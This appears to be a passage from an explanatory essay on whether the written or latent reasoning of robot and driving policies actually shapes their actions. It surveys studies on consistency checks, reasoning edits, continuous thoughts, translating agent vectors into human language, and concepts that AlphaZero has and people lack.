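reward = −path error + Σ ln *c*<sub>i</sub>

Here *c*<sub>i</sub> is Pinocchio's probability that check *i* succeeds. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.1, the sum drops to −2.72, so a single clear inconsistency carries a large penalty. A further term rewarded the right text format.

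The researchers trained on American driving scenes and tested on about 20,000 German ones.

| What reinforcement learning rewarded | Passed all five checks | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's checks | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio's model had a pass rate 4 and 18 percentage points higher than those of the two main alternatives, but its path error was about 4% higher than the best in the table. The gain came from the last two checks, which compare the path with the text. The model rewarded for agreeing with experts did better on the first two. Gemini also judged the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect biases in how Gemini scores.

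In a further test, Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Pinocchio's model responded correctly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes compared with three.

In this test, the path of Pinocchio's model responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, about four times as often as the path and reasoning both did. In most of those scenes, even after training for consistency, the model apparently reacted to something in the picture that its reasoning didn't properly account for.

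### Changing the text while the policy runs

Other researchers have changed the reasoning text directly, a method similar to intervening on activations. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving model's reasoning with an incorrect version without changing the images or weights. Its score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%, so the model clearly used its text. The result also shows why this reliance can be dangerous, since a car that always follows its reasoning will drive at a pedestrian the reasoning leaves out.

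Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, corrected reasoning instead of corrupting it. They trained a separate model to predict, partway through a reasoning text, whether the finished text would be correct, and to shift the choice of words when that seemed unlikely. They tested this method on Alpamayo 1.5 and on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm.

In one driving scene, Alpamayo planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, even though the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When given the correct reasoning instead, it slowed down, and its path error fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. Overall, Karnik and colleagues' method raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, it cut the collision rate by 30.4%. They had picked these drives because the uncorrected model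 strayed far from the recorded route, so a second attempt might have gone better by chance alone. But the method also did better than choosing the best of four uncorrected reasoning texts, which is harder to explain by chance.

DeepThinkVLA responded differently. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success across 1,509 simulated episodes hardly changed. Karnik and colleagues therefore measure separately whether a model's reasoning can be improved and whether the improvement affects its actions.

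Yet an earlier experiment found that reasoning text strongly affects this same model. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers swapped the object named in DeepThinkVLA's instruction, using tasks in which only language determines the goal. Supplying the reasoning that the model writes for the correct instruction restored 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. According to Karnik and colleagues, the same work found that the model's actions depend on the objects named in the text but hardly on spatial terms or the order of the steps.

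The two results are compatible if a text can be only partly faithful. Suppose the robot writes "I am holding the cream cheese, so I will move it to the bowl". The words "cream cheese" may have determined where the arm went, while "holding" may have had no effect because the cameras already show the gripper. A reader can't tell from the text which words affected the action, so researchers have to test each kind of statement separately.

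Duan and colleagues use a simpler test, which cuts the reasoning short. They make the policy act after only the first *i* steps and compare that action, *A*<sub>i</sub>, with the action after the full text, *A*:

score = ‖*A*<sub>i</sub> − *A*‖<sub>1</sub>

The double bars mean adding up the absolute differences between the two movements. If the full text leads to a movement of (8, 2, 0) millimetres and the shortened text to (5, 2, 1), the score is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. A high score suggests that the missing steps affected the movement.

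The scores were notably low when the policy had to act before writing any reasoning, which means its action was close to the one it took with the whole text. Duan and colleagues think this is because they built the policy on OpenVLA, which had already learned to act without reasoning. A high score would be harder to interpret, because it would show that the text changed the movement but not that the movement changed in the way the text describes. Cutting the text short might also change the action simply because the policy was not trained on unfinished texts.

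### Making the action follow the text

If a policy doesn't reliably follow its own plan, engineers can check its movements against the plan before the robot carries them out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found that the written plans of their robot policy were right every time on familiar tasks, and that most failures came from the movement. The plan might be to pick up the soup while the arm picked up the cream cheese. Their method works in three stages:

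1. The policy proposes ten action sequences for the current step of its plan.
2. A simulator predicts how the scene will look after each one.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted picture with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The robot succeeded 94% to 97% of the time on familiar tasks. On new combinations of those tasks, the method improved on earlier ones by up to 15%. Success fell to 45% with an unfamiliar camera angle and background, which was still well above the alternatives.

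The check lets the text affect the robot's actions, even if the text has no effect inside the policy. If someone changes "soup" to "butter" in the plan, different action sequences pass. But the check can only choose among the sequences the policy proposes. If each sequence independently has a 30% chance of carrying out the plan, at least one of ten will do so 97% of the time. If each has a 2% chance, that falls to 18%. And if the policy always reaches for the soup can's usual spot, none of the ten will get to the can once it has moved.

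Wu and colleagues also tested the method only in simulation, where copies of the simulator made the predictions. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, which would add errors. With ten proposals, each decision took 347 milliseconds.

An older idea is to train the agent to depend on its reports. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, call a report correlationally faithful if the agent's behaviour fits it, and causally faithful if changing the report changes the behaviour to match. Their agent moved through a simulated space with a duck in each of four outer rooms. Each duck had a made-up tag, such as "dax" or "plork", and the agent earned a reward for collecting the duck with the requested tag. It had to remember where each duck was, and it continually reported which room it believed each tag was in.

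Feeding the reports back into the network made almost no difference, because the agent's memory already contained the same information. Roy and colleagues therefore reset the memory at random moments to its state at the start of the episode, but still gave the network the latest report. The agent then had to learn to act on its reports to keep earning rewards.

They then inserted false reports that placed the requested duck in a random room. Agents trained this way went to that room far more often than the others. The effect was weaker when the reports were sentences that covered only one tag.

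However, the researchers had to reset the agent's memory whenever they inserted a false report. The test therefore shows that the agent acts on its report when it remembers nothing else, but an agent with its memory intact might ignore the report. The method may also be harder to apply to a VLA, which can see most of what its text describes in the current picture. Engineers would presumably have to hide parts of the picture too.

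### Explaining afterwards, or reasoning in vectors

Written reasoning is slow, and the original method took about 5 seconds per step in Duan and colleagues' simulated tests. Because only 8.4% of the plan changes from one step to the next, they reused old text and generated the parts in parallel, which cut the time to 2.2 seconds. Letting the robot act while the text was still updating cut it to 0.7 seconds, with an average success rate of 77.5%, compared with 70.3% for the original method. But cutting the reasoning short generally changed the actions of this fastest version less, probably because its text described an earlier moment.

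Lin and colleagues tried reversing the order, so that the model acts first and explains itself afterwards. In driving and robot manipulation, this worked better than either reasoning first or leaving out the reasoning. They suggest that learning to explain can still improve how a model processes what it sees. The act-first and reason-first models also differed in training, so the order at run time may not account for the whole gain. An explanation written afterwards may be accurate, but it can't have caused the action it explains, and editing it wouldn't change that action.

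In 2026, several groups went further and replaced the written reasoning with vectors. A language model normally converts its last activations into a word, which becomes its next input. With a "continuous thought", the activations themselves become the next input. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) applies this to robots, so the policy doesn't have to generate a long text before it acts.

In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that language is also too coarse for controlling movement. A step such as "put the cup on the plate" covers many action chunks and gives little detail about what the arm should do in the next half second. Their policy instead computes up to two thoughts, each encoded as 128 numbers, and uses them to generate the next 16 actions. During training, a second copy of the model, with slowly updated weights, must also predict the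 right actions from these numbers. This is meant to stop the thoughts from becoming a code that only one network can use.

On LIBERO-PRO, the policy's average success rate was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. The gap was larger on tests with moved objects, where the policy succeeded 39.3% of the time and π0.5 26.8%. The policy's average success rate on parts of tasks was 40.4% higher than π0.5's on one real robot and 26.3% higher on another. Removing the thoughts made the policy worse at handling moved objects and changed tasks, which suggests that the thoughts are functional in Foutter and colleagues' sense.

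These thoughts are vectors, so people can't read them as they would a sentence. Wu, Matsushima and Ota compress them into points on a plot. In one run, somebody threw a pair of green socks from the robot's left to its right, and the points moved towards the region they occupied when the socks had started on the right. A person who has seen plots of both kinds of run can recognise the change. But she can't tell from the plot whether the vectors encode the socks, their position or the arm movement needed to reach them, and she can't correct the robot by deleting a word.

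Engineers could train a model to put such vectors into words, but they have no correct answers to train it on. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) points out that nobody can write down the right continuous thought as an example, the way people can write out the steps of an argument. The paper, which studies vision-language models rather than robots, proposes training a model to explain its own vectors in language. Those explanations could also be unfaithful. If a robot explained a vector as "go round the laptop", engineers would have to test that by changing the vector and checking whether the explanation and the route both changed.

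## Translation, and concepts for which people have no word

If engineers could reliably translate an agent's vectors into words, the agent wouldn't have to use human categories. It could keep whatever representation suits its task, and people would work with the translation. This is a serious challenge to the claim that agents working alongside people must have representations compatible with human knowledge. A second challenge is that some of an agent's best concepts may have no human counterpart, so there would be nothing to translate them into.

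### Messages that lead to the same beliefs

Translation systems for human languages usually learn from texts that exist in both languages, but no such texts exist for a network's vectors. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) presents a way to translate the messages agents send each other without such texts. In one of the paper's games, two simulated cars have to cross a junction without seeing each other, and at every step each sends the other a list of 64 numbers. The cars developed this code during training. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the cars are reporting their coordinates or only announcing that they are entering the junction.

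Andreas and colleagues treat two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Let β<sub>z</sub>(*x*) be the probability that a listener gives to situation *x* after receiving message *z*. By Bayes' rule, it depends on how often speakers send *z* in that situation and on how likely the situation already was, given what the listener can see. The researchers estimate the first part for the agents from the agents' own policy, and for human phrases from records of people describing the same things or playing the same game. The mismatch between an agent's message *z* and a human phrase *z*′ is then

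*q*(*z*, *z*′) = average over contexts of Σ<sub>*x*</sub> β<sub>z</sub>(*x*) · ln(β<sub>z</sub>(*x*) / β<sub>z′</sub>(*x*))

It is 0 if the two messages produce identical beliefs, and the best translation is the phrase with the smallest mismatch.

Suppose a robot signals which drink it is about to bring to a person's desk. It could be coffee in an open mug, coffee in a mug with a lid, or water in an open glass, all equally likely. The robot has a separate signal for each, but the only human phrases are "hot drink" and "cold drink". When the robot signals the open mug, a listener who knows the code is certain of the open mug. A listener who hears "hot drink" instead gives it a probability of ½, so the mismatch is ln(1 / 0.5), or 0.69. If she hears "cold drink", she gives it zero probability, and the mismatch is infinite. The best translation is therefore "hot drink", and the 0.69 reflects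 the lost information about whether the mug has a lid.

That loss matters if she is deciding whether to move her laptop. "Cold drink" would work better, because she would move the laptop after falsely picturing an open glass. Andreas and colleagues give a similar example with shapes and levers, and reject translations that only produce the right action, because they want people to understand the system. They also prove that matching beliefs limits how much reward is lost. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the listener acts rationally, a translation with mismatch *q* lowers the average reward by at most √(2*q*). This bound is 0.2 for a mismatch of 0.02, but 1.18 for a mismatch of 0.69. Since 1.18 is more than the whole reward, the bound guarantees nothing useful when no human phrase fits well.

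The tests in *Translating Neuralese* used games about colours, birds and driving. A listener received a message and had to choose which of two situations the speaker was in, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers trained a model to stand in for human listeners, and it agreed with real people's choices in 77% to 83% of cases.

| Speaker and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
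|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, no translation | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Agent to human model, most common phrase | 72% | 57% | 45% |
| Agent to human model, matching beliefs | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Person to human model, no translation | 83% | 77% | 77% |

"Most common phrase" means the one people used most often in the situations where the agent sent its message. Matching beliefs did better in every game, because that phrase may convey little information. In the colour and bird games, the translated agents were about as clear as people. In driving, they did only slightly better than guessing, although people's own short messages worked well. Driving resembles a robot's work more than naming colours does, because it takes many steps and leaves more to talk about.

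### Putting a plan into words before acting

A robot's activations usually aren't messages to anyone. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, AAMAS 2026) instead translates an agent's plans. The agent uses Dreamer, a method that learns a compressed model of the world and imagines sequences of future states in it. People can't read these states, and a list of planned actions wouldn't be enough, since people can't tell from "wipe the table" what will happen to the things on it. Barker and Leonetti therefore translate both the actions and the states the agent expects.

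During training, a program with access to the simulator's true state describes each stretch of the agent's behaviour in English. A translator network learns to produce the same description from the agent's internal states. Training on the translator's errors also adjusts the world model, which pushes it towards states that are easy to translate.

To test the translator, the researchers have the agent imagine 16 steps and translate them. The agent then carries out the plan while the program describes what happens, and the researchers score how closely the two descriptions match. The match was consistently high in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and lower and more variable in a realistic simulated kitchen. Making the states translatable didn't significantly affect the agent's performance in Crafter and seemed to improve it in the kitchen. This is modest evidence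 against the worry that using human terms must make an agent less capable.

The translator also lets people set goals. In a small grid world, Barker and Leonetti rewarded an agent whenever the translation of its imagined states included a phrase such as going to the red key. The agent learned to reach all four goals they tried, with no reward from the environment.

Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that a mismatch between the two descriptions could come from the translation or from the world model. If the agent expects to grasp a cup and the cup slips, a perfect translation of its plan gets a poor score. A bad translation could also get a good score, if the translator describes what usually happens rather than what the agent imagined.

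The translator's vocabulary is also limited to what the designers wrote into the describing program. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot might carry red wine through a newly carpeted room. If the program has no term for carpets, the translator will output only that the robot is bringing the wine.

Translation also cannot supply a distinction the agent lacks, such as whether there is a laptop in the way. An agent can therefore rely on translating its own representation only if that representation is human-compatible. Because translation is possible, there is good reason not to require agents to *think* in human categories, but translation still requires this weaker kind of compatibility.

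### Chess ideas that grandmasters had to learn

The chess system AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't.

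They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses its moves by exploring possible continuations, so for each position the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They then looked for a concept vector *v* that gives the preferred continuation a higher score at every step:

minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> such that *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every step *t*

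Here *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> are the activations along the preferred and the rejected continuation. Minimising ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, the sum of the absolute values in *v*, keeps the concept simple by setting most entries of *v* to zero. As written, a vector of all zeros would meet the condition, so a usable version needs a margin. For a concept AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

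Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position. The researchers filtered them in two stages:

1. *Can another agent learn it?* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
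2. *Is it new?* They tested whether they could reconstruct the vector more accurately from activations produced by AlphaZero's games than from those produced by human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Only about 17 or 18 in every 1,000 candidates passed both stages. However, the novelty test compares games, not knowledge, so a concept that grandmasters know but seldom get to use could still pass.

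Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
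|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% afterwards. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. One concept involved quiet moves that prepare a sacrifice much later. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used its bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, which weakened the opponent's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept had put the bishop straight on its natural square. That grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

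The improvement is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts can't be much below 0.3, so 0.12 understates the uncertainty. They also acknowledge that the lesson may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. Training some grandmasters on random AlphaZero positions would have tested this, as the same control did for the earlier version of AlphaZero.

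There is also weaker evidence that AlphaZero acts on these concepts than that people can learn from them. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a theme when the researchers strengthened the matching concept vector in its activations, for some concepts. But those were known human concepts, which came with labelled puzzles.

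### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts without words for them, but they would struggle to discuss what they had learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words for such concepts. They accept that people may be able to describe a concept at length in existing words, but think a long description is too hard to combine with other words. People who have the word "house" can easily form "houseboat". A new word also helps people avoid mistaking a model's concept for a human one. Researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, and the name suggests that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment, but the two may only overlap.

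Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. Each prompt in the training data contains the word and comes with a preferred response and a rejected one. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves as before when the word is absent.

Two of their three experiments teach a model a human concept. In one, a new word for varied answers helped Google's Gemma model guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and even after 100 guesses its expected chance of having found the right number was about 20%.

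The third experiment goes the other way. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between those it rated highest and lowest. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" this word, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was the opposite of the word, Gemma refused to give one, and its lowest-rated responses were often refusals. A person could learn something about Gemma's standards this way, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone did, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it.

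Hewitt and colleagues also consider the view that machines' concepts will converge on ours as models improve, which has some support from AlphaZero's human-like concepts. They reply that superhuman systems will widen the gap, because by definition people don't yet know how to do what such systems do. That doesn't quite follow, since a system can outplay people just by calculating more with familiar concepts. Schut and colleagues list sheer computing power as one possible source of superhuman ability, alongside new knowledge.

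Both studies fit a 2021 proposal by Kambhampati and colleagues that people and agents should both add to the vocabulary they share. An agent that lacks a concept can ask a person for it, and can help her by highlighting the part of the scene it can't account for. When people lack the concept, the agent may have to teach it to them, using methods from tutoring software. Kambhampati and colleagues call this process "vocabulary reconciliation", which also includes correcting words that the two sides apply differently. Schut and colleagues provide an example of the teaching, and Hewitt and colleagues provide a way to name what either side has taught.

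### Skills that people can't put into words either

Chess is an unusually favourable case because both players see the whole board, the moves are discrete, and a stronger player can supply the answer to any puzzle. The learners were also among the best players in the world, and Schut and colleagues suspected that only such experts would be close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from it. The owner of a household robot has no comparable training. Language models are also a favourable case, because they learn from text in which people have already expressed their concepts.

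Much of what a robot learns is physical skill that is difficult to put into words, such as how hard to grip a thin glass or when to close its hand on a falling spoon. People can do both, but few could say how many newtons they use or which cue they use to time the catch. So the lack of a word for a robot's grip doesn't show that the robot has an alien concept. A demonstration will often teach such a skill better than a description, whether the learner is a person or a robot.

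People working beside the robot also don't need most of this knowledge. Someone taking a glass from its hand needs to know when it will let go, and the force at each fingertip matters to her only because it affects that. Translation by shared beliefs suits this case well, because "I'll let go when you pull" can give her the right expectation without specifying any forces. An engineer investigating why the robot breaks glasses needs the finer detail, so she and the engineer may need different translations of the same activations.

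Some of a robot's concepts may still be new to people. It might detect from tiny vibrations that a glass is about to slip, well before anyone could see it. A person would then need to learn a new category, "about to slip", from examples, much as the grandmasters did. She would only need to recognise from the arm's behaviour what it was going to do, without feeling the vibrations or copying the grip.

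Compatibility with human knowledge can therefore still require that concepts people don't already have be teachable to those who must rely on them. Engineers could test this by adapting the chess experiment and adding the control it lacked. One group would watch 20 handovers chosen to illustrate "about to slip", another would watch 20 random ones, and both would then predict what the robot will do with new glasses. If the first group did no better than the second, the concept would not yet be compatible with what those people know, even if it worked well for the robot.
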